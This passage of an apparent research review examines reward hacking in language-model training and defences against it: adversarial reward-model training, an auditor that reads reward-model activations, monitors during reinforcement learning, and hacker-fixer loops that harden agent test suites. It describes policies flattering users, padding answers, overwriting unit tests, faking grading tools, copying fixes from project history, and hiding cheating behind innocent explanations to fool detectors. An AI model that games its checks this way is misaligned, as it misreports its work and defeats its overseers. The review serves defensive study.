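| Attack | Standard success (%) | Strict success (%) |
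|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100 | 100 |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8 | 0 |
| Training an ordinary policy for three times the best length | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Rewriting in another style, such as Shakespearean English | 0 | 0 |

The most informative comparison is with the over-trained policy, which often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Waiting for an ordinary policy to write bad responses is therefore a slow way to collect them.

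The low score for synonyms is less informative, because a more extensive search does far better. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps, testing 256 candidates at each step. With word swaps proposed by a language model, 99.3 percent of the rejected responses scored higher than the preferred response on an ordinary reward model. Tamber and colleagues used a different measure of success, but their result shows that small edits can defeat a reward model when the attacker has enough attempts.

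Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Success of Adv-RM's attacks (%) | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
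| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Human annotators judged that the synonym attack and the over-trained policy succeeded between 13 and 24 percent of the time. Each large model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation.

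The attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. For attacks on the 340B model, this follows from the method, because the 70B model served as the second reward model and the attacker was rewarded for finding responses to which the 70B model gave low scores.

The human results also roughly indicate how reliable the automatic labels are. For two of the three targets, people did not find the attack worse in about one in five or six cases. Such pairs would add noise to the training data. The share of wrong labels in the retraining experiments is unknown because they used smaller reward models, for which there are no human judgements.

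Llama 405B's 24 percent is a reason to be cautious about model judges. Counting a verdict only if the judge chose the same response in both orders lowers the figure somewhat, but Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fooled the judge.

### Training a policy against the repaired model

Adv-RM is useful in practice if a policy can train for longer against the new reward model before starting to exploit it. With reward models trained on real human preferences, policies trained using Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiments with the stand-in, the best policy was only slightly better than without Adv-RM, and the main benefit was that quality held up as training continued. A developer who could always stop training at the right moment would therefore gain little from Adv-RM, but nobody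 can identify that moment without a measure of true quality.

This test is more independent than it may look, because the policy is rewarded for a high score from one reward model, not for making a second one disagree. Its main weakness is that models, including Llama 405B, did all the judging in the experiments with real preferences.

The repaired model was 84.0 percent accurate on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 83.3 percent for the conventional one. This small difference would not have predicted that training would stay stable for much longer with the repaired model. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, because each of the two rounds requires training an attacker and another reward model.

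### When the attack stops working

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of training, when their attack no longer succeeded and a third round would have added few new examples. However, failing to find an exploit with one's own attack is only weak statistical evidence that none exists.

The retrained reward models might still be vulnerable to other attackers. Bukharin and colleagues tried synonym swaps and style changes on ordinary reward models but, as Tamber and colleagues point out, did not test the retrained ones against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues' results with their own reward models suggest that this omission matters. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded after different kinds of adversarial training.

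| Attacks used in training | Simple character and word edits (%) | Swaps chosen using the model's weights (%) | Swaps proposed by a language model (%) | Inserted irrelevant sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Swaps chosen using the model's weights | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

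Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack, but the language model's word swaps still succeeded 97.7 percent of the time. The training helped somewhat against the swaps, which then needed an average of 74 steps instead of 49. Testing only with inserted sentences would have made the reward model seem nearly unbreakable.

The other gap is specific to methods that rely on disagreement between reward models. Adv-RM's attack fails if the target no longer has an exploitable flaw, but it also fails if the second model shares the target's flaw. Suppose both reward models learned from comparisons in which the longer answer usually won, and both give a padded, mediocre answer a score of 2. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward for that answer is 2 − 20 = −18, so training steers the attacker away from padding. A policy trained against the target gets 2 points for the same answer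 and learns to pad.

### Errors that both models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why no calculation on the scores alone can fix this. Leaving aside constant offsets, each model's score is

$$R_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_j$ is model $j$'s own error. The plain gap between two models is $u_1 - u_2$, so the shared error cancels out completely. Adv-RM's weighted difference is

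$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2.$$

The shared error remains here, but only as part of the sum $q + c$, and with $\lambda = 10$ the attacker loses 9 points for each point of shared error. If both models give a score of 2, the response could be mediocre with a shared error of 2 or good with no error. Adding more models to the comparison does not help if they share the error too. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a human label or a test of the answer.

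In practice, models trained on the same data share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model, differing only in random seed, and built five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. When one reward model picked the best of many responses, those built on the same copy overrated its choice, while those built on other copies scored it noticeably lower. Some of a reward model's errors therefore come from pretraining, before any training on human preferences.

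Even reward models from different copies shared some weaknesses. Policies trained against the average of five such models came to write about half their helpful answers as lists, although only 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Their summaries also doubled in length. All five reward models gave these outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ on cases near the boundary between good and bad, but can be wrong in the same way on responses far from anything in their training data, which strong optimisation tends to lead a policy to produce.

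The two reward models in Adv-RM's experiments with the stand-in differed only in the order of their training data, so they were more alike than any of these pairs. A second model from another developer, as in the attack on the Skywork model, should expose more of the target's errors. But it will also make errors of its own, and when it scores a good response too low, Adv-RM may label that response as an attack.

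Formenti and colleagues give a rough measure of how many errors one can miss by looking for disagreement. They trained two policies against each other. One learned to write responses that its opponent would find hard to exploit, and the other learned to write alternatives that made the five preference models disagree as much as possible. On new prompts, the comparisons they flagged for high disagreement contained 49.2 percent of the models' errors. The other half went unflagged because the models disagreed too little, even though the five had been trained on different prompts. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the models on the errors they found, and say it remains to be shown whether doing so would make the models more robust.

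Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if every reward model overrates it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues compare Adv-RM with their own method, which looks for signs of exploitation in the reward model's internal activity. They attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that the reward models share.

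## The hacker-auditor game: detecting undeserved reward inside the reward model

Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method that Beigi and colleagues compared with Adv-RM, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second network, the Auditor, to check its scores. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to a score, to estimate the probability that a response deserved its score. In the first stage, the Auditor and a policy called the Hacker train against each other, with the Hacker supplying examples of undeserved scores. In the second stage, a new policy learns from the reward model as usual, except that its reward shrinks when the Auditor's estimate is low.

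### Why activations can reveal what the score hides

For each response, the Auditor receives the 4,096 numbers that the reward model's last layer would reduce to a single score. As a drastic simplification, suppose that only two of them matter. One measures how accurate the response is, the other measures how much it agrees with the user, and the score is their sum. An accurate response that contradicts the user might have values of 0.8 and 0.1, and a flattering response that is wrong might have 0.1 and 0.8. Both score 0.9, but a network that receives both values can tell the responses apart.

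This works only if exploits detectably change the activations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides separate evidence that they can. In that study's reward model, responses that exploited the model lay far from the cluster of responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning, while normal responses stayed close to it. The distance alone was enough to warn of exploitation, without an attacker. However, that reward model was trained to discard information irrelevant to human preferences, so the outliers may be less obvious in an ordinary one.

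An internal check may also catch exploits that a KL penalty misses. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little effect on the KL divergence.

### What the Hacker is rewarded for

The Hacker starts as a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, $\pi_0$. Its objective has three terms:

$$J_H = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(h)\big] - \beta_H\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

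$R$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the reward model's activations on prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $A(h)$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the score was earned. The first term rewards a high score, the second rewards evading detection by the Auditor, and the third is the usual KL penalty. Beigi and colleagues set $\lambda_A$ to 0.5 and $\beta_H$ to 0.1.

If a response has a score of 0.9 and the Auditor gives it a probability of 0.21, the first two terms add up to 0.12. If the Hacker rewords the response and the probability rises to 0.89, the sum rises to 0.84. The logarithm makes the penalty largest for obvious exploits. At a probability of 0.01, the second term alone is −2.3.

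This objective does not require the response to be bad. The Hacker has no answer key, so some of its high-scoring responses will be good and should not count as exploits.

### Choosing which responses count as exploits

Beigi and colleagues select the exploit examples with a suspicion score,

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ reflects how much reward the response gained compared with responses that people have already judged. $C$ runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the response agrees with the preference data. A response is suspicious if it gained a lot of reward without resembling what people preferred.

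Suppose that for some prompt the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 1, the rejected response 0 and the Hacker's response 2. The Hacker's response outscores the preferred one by as much as the preferred one outscores the rejected one, so $G$ is large. If $C$ is 0.1, then $S = 0.9G$, and the response is a strong candidate for the exploit set. If $C$ is 0.9, then $S = 0.1G$. The suspicion is a ninth as large for the same reward, because the response may be better than the preferred one.

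The formula replaces Adv-RM's second reward model and has a similar limitation. The method can find places where the reward model departs from the preference data, but not mistakes in the data itself. If people usually preferred the longer answer, a padded one will have a high $C$ and a low $S$, so the Auditor never learns that padding is an exploit.

### Training the Auditor

The Auditor is a small network of three or four layers, with 25 to 50 million parameters. It learns from genuine responses and from the selected exploits, using the loss

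$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[\log A(h)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{exploit}}[\log(1 - A(h))] \;+\; \lambda_C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}.$$

The first two terms push its probability towards 1 for genuine responses and towards 0 for exploits. The third, weighted by $\lambda_C = 0.1$, is a contrastive loss, which trains the network to represent examples similarly only if they have the same label.

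Removing the contrastive term lowered the Auditor's average AUC from 0.82 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Policies trained with this weaker Auditor gamed 26.2 percent of coding problems, up from 18.4 percent. Using only the contrastive term worked even less well, because it separates the two groups without producing a usable probability. Detecting length bias required the smallest Auditor and detecting code gaming required the largest, but increasing the Auditor's size to 85 million parameters helped little.

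The Hacker trains for five updates, then the Auditor for one. This matches Hammond and Adam-Day's advice to update the attacking side faster. Because the Hacker has some time to adapt before each Auditor update, the Auditor trains on exploits aimed at its current weaknesses. Sycophancy in the final policy was 40.6 percent with three Hacker updates per Auditor update, 36.4 percent with five, 36.1 percent with seven and 38.2 percent with ten.

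Two devices keep the alternating training stable. First, a replay buffer holds 1,000 earlier examples, so the Auditor keeps training on old exploits after the Hacker has moved on to new ones. Reducing the buffer to 250 examples raised sycophancy to 40.7 percent, while doubling it made almost no difference. Second, the Hacker trains against a slow-moving copy of the Auditor. After each update, the copy's weights become 99.5 percent of their old value plus 0.5 percent of the Auditor's current value. If the Auditor changed once and then stayed fixed, the copy would take about 138 updates to move halfway to the new weights. This keeps the Hacker's target nearly stationary even when the Auditor fluctuates.

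Beigi and colleagues also compared three objectives for the Hacker:

| What the Hacker maximises, besides the KL term | Verified exploit yield | Sycophancy in the final policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $R + \lambda \log A$ | 0.71 | 36.4 |
| $R - \lambda(1 - A)$ | 0.63 | 37.6 |
| $R \times A^{\gamma}$ | 0.44 | 39.8 |

The third objective is the reward that the policy receives in the second stage. Beigi and colleagues say its yield is low because good responses also maximise it, which draws the Hacker towards ordinary good behaviour. But good responses also do well under the other two objectives, so the difference is one of degree. The result is encouraging for the second stage, because a policy trained on this reward seems less inclined to look for exploits than the Hacker was.

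Doubling $\lambda_A$ to 1, which made the Hacker more evasive, reduced sycophancy from 36.4 to 34.9 percent and code gaming from 18.4 to 17.5 percent. But helpfulness also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9, and the share of coding problems solved at the first attempt fell from 38.4 to 35.8 percent. An Auditor trained on subtler exploits may also flag more good responses as exploits.

### Telling earned scores from undeserved ones

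To test the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 known exploits, all with reward scores above 0.85. They compared the Auditor with GPT-4, which read the text of each response and judged how likely it was to be genuine.

| Average score | Genuine responses | Exploits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
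| Auditor | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The reward model did poorly because the set was selected to contain only responses with high scores. The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative because it shows that much of the evidence is visible in the text, so some of what the Auditor detects can be found without access to activations. The Auditor was also trained on exploits like these, whereas GPT-4 was only prompted. A language model trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline.

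A second concern is that the genuine responses and the exploits come from different sources, so an Auditor could separate them by recognising the Hacker's writing style. This would be another case of the "tells" that Anil and colleagues described. The second stage provides some evidence against this, because one policy writes every response there. An Auditor that recognised only authorship would reduce all rewards by about the same amount and do little to steer the policy away from exploits.

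The Auditor's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.84 even on the kind of exploit it was trained on, which means it ranked an exploit above a genuine response in roughly one of every five or six pairs. The second stage therefore has to tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

### Reducing the reward for suspected exploits

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the gated reward

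$$R_{\text{gated}} = R(x,y) \times A(h)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly a low Auditor probability reduces the reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the Auditor has no effect. Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 0.9, but the Auditor assigns a probability of 0.89 to the first and 0.21 to the second. With $\gamma = 2$, the first receives a reward of 0.9 × 0.89² = 0.71 and the second receives 0.9 × 0.21² = 0.04, so the policy receives about 18 times as much reward for the first.

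The Auditor's mistakes do more harm at high severity. With $\gamma = 8$, even the response with a probability of 0.89 would have its reward cut from 0.9 to 0.35. Beigi and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and found that the quality of the policy's work peaked at 2 for sycophancy and length, and at 3 for code. Choosing the exponent this way requires some measure of true quality, which developers usually lack when they resort to a reward model.

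The Hacker's examples could instead go into the reward model's own training data, as in Adv-RM. Keeping the reward model fixed prevents its activations from shifting while the Auditor learns to read them. But the reward model's errors remain, and the policy avoids them only as long as the Auditor detects them.

### The problem of negative scores

Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one towards zero. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula often give negative scores, because only the differences between scores matter. Suppose that two poor responses both score −2. With $\gamma = 2$, the gate changes the honest response's score to −1.58 (Auditor probability 0.89) and the suspected exploit's to −0.09 (Auditor probability 0.21), so the exploit receives the higher reward.

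The choice of zero matters even if every score is positive. Adding 10 points to all the scores leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged, but it widens the gap between the two gated rewards in the earlier example from 0.67 to 8.15. The gate therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero.

The reward scores in the detection test average about 0.9, and Beigi and colleagues describe them as probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1 the gate works as intended. Raw scores need converting first, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, describe a suitable conversion:

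$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the reward model's probability that the policy's response is preferred to the reference. If the reference scores 0, a score of −2 becomes 0.12. After gating, the honest response receives 0.094 and the suspected exploit 0.005, so the honest response correctly ranks higher again.

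Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) take this precaution in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, where a related method multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as the response gets longer. Their analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and they apply the same kind of conversion to reward-model scores before multiplying.

The conversion also limits reward hacking by itself, because raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the reward. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model on raw scores, it ended up losing nearly every comparison with the model it started from. When trained on converted scores, it won about 71 percent of comparisons on the same benchmark. A test of a gate on converted scores therefore needs a baseline policy trained on converted scores without the gate. Otherwise, improvements attributed to the gate may come from the conversion.

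### Results on flattery, padding and test gaming

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of exploit. The policy could gain reward in the chat task by agreeing with users who were wrong, in the summarisation task by writing longer summaries, and in the coding task by manipulating unit tests instead of solving the problem. They compared the method with ordinary training using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

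With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the method reduced sycophancy from 67.6 percent under PPO to 36.4 percent, and code gaming from 56.9 to 18.4 percent. The policy's helpfulness score was 78.6, and it solved 38.4 percent of coding problems on the first attempt. Its summaries averaged 157 tokens and scored 25.0 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

The results for the older Llama-2-7B were similar. The table compares these results with other defences. ODIN trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. InfoRM is the earlier version of the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. The filtering method removes responses with unusually high rewards. The "Solved" column for coding gives the share of problems solved on tests the policy never saw in training.

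| Llama-2-7B | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Code gaming (%) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| PPO | 72.4 | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ODIN | 51.6 | 63.4 | 195 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 33.5 |
| InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
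| Average of several reward models | 52.8 | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Filtering | 55.1 | 50.3 | 241 | 22.6 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 38.4 | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

The other defences reduced hacking but lost much of the helpfulness gained from PPO. Auditing kept all of that gain and brought sycophancy nearly back to its starting level. The pattern holds across three tasks and three random seeds, so it is probably not luck.

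The coding results are the easiest to interpret because hidden tests, rather than a language model, measured success. Compared with PPO, auditing reduced gaming by 41.7 percentage points, but the share of problems solved rose by only 1.6 points. These figures suggest that most of the attempts that would have been gamed became honest failures instead, although Beigi and colleagues write that suppressing exploits redirects training towards real problem-solving. Honest failures are still better for users because they are easier to notice.

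Gaming also remained more than four times as common as it was before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 decided which solutions counted as gaming, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

### Exploits and detection in new domains

Beigi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to test whether a Hacker trained on one task also exploits others, and whether an Auditor trained on one task also protects others. They first trained the Hacker on a single task and measured its behaviour on all three tasks without further training.

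| Behaviour measured (%) | Before training | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on code gaming | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2 | 72.4 | 41.8 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
| Length bias | 8.1 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 31.4 | 78.1 |
| Code gaming | 4.2 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 61.3 | 59.7 |

A Hacker trained only on code became much more sycophantic, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues also report that training on all three tasks produced more hacking than training on any single task, but their figures show this only for length bias. On sycophancy and code gaming, the combined Hacker hacked slightly less than the Hacker trained on that task alone.

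*Countdown-Code* provides separate evidence of transfer, though within programming. Models that learned to cheat on its arithmetic puzzles later exploited tests in HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. One coding model's rate of hacking on HumanEval rose from 4 to 41 percent. It cheated differently there than on the puzzles, so it had learned something more general than a single trick.

Detection transferred less evenly. The next table gives each Auditor's AUC on the three tasks, followed by the behaviour of policies trained with it.

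| Auditor trained on | AUC, sycophancy | AUC, length | AUC, code | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length bias | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |

The reward model seems to represent sycophancy and padding similarly. An Auditor trained on either detects the other nearly as well, and a two-dimensional map of the reward model's activations shows them in almost the same region, with code gaming in a separate cluster. Such maps distort distances, but the AUCs support the same grouping.

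The Auditor transfers to and from code even less well than the policies' behaviour suggests. An Auditor with an AUC of 0.58 on code is only slightly better than chance, yet gaming fell from 61.3 percent under PPO to 48.2 percent. An ordinary KL penalty reduced it to 48.5 percent without an Auditor. The gate may work here largely by shrinking all rewards, which gives the KL penalty in the second stage more relative weight. In transfer between sycophancy and length, the borrowed Auditor did far better than a KL penalty, with summaries of 178 tokens instead of 268.

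Training one Auditor on all three tasks solved most of the problem. With this Auditor, sycophancy was 39.2 percent, summary length was 165 tokens and code gaming was 21.4 percent, all close to the results of the specialised Auditors. One Auditor can handle several kinds of exploit, as long as the Hacker was trained on each of them.

### Training a policy against a frozen Auditor

The Hacker and Auditor co-evolve only in the first stage. In the second stage, the policy can discover exploits that the Hacker never tried, and the Auditor no longer learns from them. The Auditor's accuracy on the Hacker's exploits may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance in the second stage.

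In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found this problem with other detectors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalised it whenever a fixed detector flagged a response. Most runs still ended in cheating, even with detectors that had been accurate before training. Simulated detectors that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time did as well or better, because their errors were random and gave the policy no pattern to exploit. When the detector was a language model, policies learned to surround their cheating with innocent-looking explanations. In 29 percent of these hacks, blocks of explanation followed the code, compared with 5 percent without a detector.

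Some of the detectors in that study read the policy's own activations, which training can change. An Auditor that reads a frozen reward model is safer in this respect, since the policy can influence it only through the text it writes. But the policies that Wong and colleagues trained first exploited the detector's existing errors, and altered their activations only later. A policy in the hacker-auditor game can also exploit the Auditor's existing errors.

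A frozen detector can nevertheless remain effective during training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a coding model for 720 steps, twice as long as the run that had first taught it to cheat. A monitor prepared before training read the model's activations. Suspicious passages were penalized, and heavily flagged responses lost their reward for passing the tests, much as they would under the Auditor's gate. Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, and the model solved more problems honestly than it did without the monitor. A simple linear probe worked about as well.

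One likely reason for the different outcomes is coverage. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's environment had three known loopholes. Before the coding model had learned to cheat, they trained the monitor on examples, written by a separate language model, of exploiting these loopholes and of solving problems honestly. The Hacker is meant to provide similar coverage when nobody has a list of loopholes. How well it does so depends on how closely its search resembles the later policy's. The gaming that remained after auditing could come from exploits that the Hacker missed, or from ones it found but the Auditor could not reliably detect. A developer could look for the first kind by returning the policy's high-scoring responses to the Auditor and resuming the game, but this would require more training, and the published procedure already took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

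The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which developers don't have if they use another company's model through an interface that returns only scores. When the verifier is an ordinary program, such as a set of unit tests, there are no activations to read.

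## Attack-and-repair loops for the tests that grade software agents

Test suites have readable, editable code instead of trainable weights, so a developer who discovers an exploit can add a check that rejects it. Doing this by hand is slow, and the same kinds of exploit keep turning up in new tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with three language-model agents: a hacker that attacks the tests, a fixer that repairs them, and a solver that checks whether legitimate solutions still pass.

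### What an agent can reach

A policy that only writes text can influence its score only through that text, but a software agent runs commands, usually inside a container (an isolated copy of a computer system with its own files and programs). Many benchmarks then run their tests in the same container, so by the time grading starts, the agent may have changed the files the tests read, the tools they call or the tests themselves.

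Some exploits take advantage of weak checks. In one task that Zhong and colleagues examined, the agent had to add a setting that makes a service wait for its disk. It added the setting as a comment, which the system ignores, and passed because the test only searched the file for the text. Other exploits tamper with the grading, for example by replacing a tool the tests use with a fake that reports success.

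An agent can also look up the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build many coding tasks from bugs that open-source projects have already fixed. The agent receives the project as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. But a full copy of the project can contain its later history, including the fix.

How often agents use exploits varies a lot between models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. On 49 tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Fable 5 had passed, they confirmed exploits on 24 percent for Opus 4.7 and 73 percent for Fable 5. The figure fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and was zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because access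 to project history and the internet may have differed between the runs.

### Hacker, fixer and solver

Zhong and colleagues first measured how common the problem was. They instructed three leading models to pass the tests for 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work without doing the tasks. The models could not see the tests' code. A language model then judged whether each passing run was an exploit. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks, or 16 percent.

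That percentage is less certain than it looks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be the same audit, with the same total of 3,632 exploit runs, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up with several of the same authors. They count 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 percent. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the first paper reports 13 exploitable tasks out of 89 and the follow-up reports 47. The follow-up does not explain the change.

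In each round, the hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task, and later attempts can draw on why earlier ones failed. If an attempt succeeds, the fixer reads a record of it and edits the tests or the container to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly against the edited tests. If the solver passes, the edit stays and the hacker attacks the repaired tests in the next round. Otherwise the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again after seeing the solver's failure. The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if all three attacks in a round fail.

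The fixer is responsible for soundness, so its edit should make the tests reject wrong work that they used to accept. The solver checks completeness by testing whether correct work still passes. Without the solver, the fixer could block every exploit by rejecting everything. But one honest solution that passes shows only that the tests accept some correct work, whereas a good benchmark should accept all of it. The published algorithm accepts an edit without rerunning the exploit on the repaired tests, so it checks soundness only when the hacker attacks again.

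Two additions help a weak hacker find more exploits. The hacker can read the tests' code, which an agent in training or evaluation normally cannot see. The fixers also share general repairs across tasks, so a weakness in common grading code needs fixing only once.

### A verifier that rejected everything

In KernelBench, models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), and are scored by how much faster the kernels run than a reference. Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer on 100 of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifier against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using only one task because all the tasks share the same grading code. Neither model could see this code, but in some attacks the model received a description of one of 15 exploits published by other groups.

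| Share that passed (%) | Gemini, given a published exploit | Gemini, no hint | Gemini, honest | Opus, no hint | Opus, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 62 | 76 | 98 | 61 | 90 |
| As the loop left it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a further repair | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 92 |

The loop stopped every attack in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the benchmark's reference solution in place of a solver. That solution never uses the standard method for loading a custom kernel, although the task instructions demonstrate it. It therefore still passed after the fixers blocked this method along with the exploits.

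After the loop, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The last row of the table shows the result. When they relaxed the round 5 verifier in the same way, Gemini's success without hints rose from 0 to 61 percent. Loosening a check is therefore safe only if other defences already cover what it was blocking, as they did by round 8.

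A rate of zero against these attackers also did not mean that the verifier was free of exploits, since the in-loop hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new ones when the run ended after 14 rounds. The test was fairly weak because the attackers wrote their programs once, without feedback, and Zhong and colleagues scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. A reinforcement learning policy cannot read the code either, but it receives a reward after each attempt and may make thousands of attempts.

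### Mixed results on varied tasks

The second case study used 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which range from configuring servers to debugging statistical programs. This time Gemini 3 Flash filled all three roles. Without hints, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by cheating in 39 percent of attempts before the repairs and 17 percent after. When given a published exploit to follow, it passed by cheating in 50 percent of attempts before the repairs and still did so in 39 percent after.

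Honest attempts passed 65 percent of the time, down from 76. In one task, debugging a logistic regression, the fixer had added a comparison with the reference solution's gradients. This caught agents that faked convergence, but it also failed honest solutions that added regularisation, a common way to prevent overfitting. The original tests were lax, so some of the other newly rejected attempts may have been honest but wrong. The 11-point fall is therefore an upper estimate of the harm.

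Repairs can also make tests easier to exploit. When Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a hacker that could not read the tests, attacks based on published exploits succeeded slightly more often afterwards. They suggest that the fixers' extra code gave those exploits more to target. A few tasks cannot be repaired, because securely erasing a file and simply deleting it look identical from inside the container.

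Zhong and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on the models for all the hardening runs, comparisons and tests. The KernelBench experiments also used eight GPUs for about two days.

### Grading outside the agent's container

All eight published Terminal-Bench exploits hijack something in the container that the tests depend on. Zeng and colleagues removed most of the opportunity for this before starting their loop. They ran each task's reference solution, noted which files it changed, and used this to list the files an agent is expected to produce. Only the listed files went to a second, clean container for grading. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar separation in the training of a coding model.

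The separation is incomplete at first because the initial list is broad and usually includes the whole working directory, so an agent may still be able to send over altered tests or tools with its work. The fixer can shorten the list as well as edit the tests. In KernelBench, the verifier has to run the submitted program to time it, so a separate process does the timing as a further precaution.

The hacker can read the current tests and the file list throughout. When it earns full reward, a language-model judge classifies the attempt as cheating, a proper completion, or a pass for unclear reasons. Proper completions do not go to the fixer. The judge plays a similar role to the Auditor in the hacker-auditor game, but it reads a summary of the attempt and part of the test output instead of a network's activations.

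A repair must then pass three checks. A reviewer looks for edits that weaken the tests or change what the task requires. The loop reruns known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a new solver attempts the task without seeing the tests or the reference solution.

The last check can find problems that the others miss. On a task to build an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after one repair, but the repair had removed a file from the transfer list, and a new honest solution needed that file. The fixer restored the file and kept the rest of the repair.

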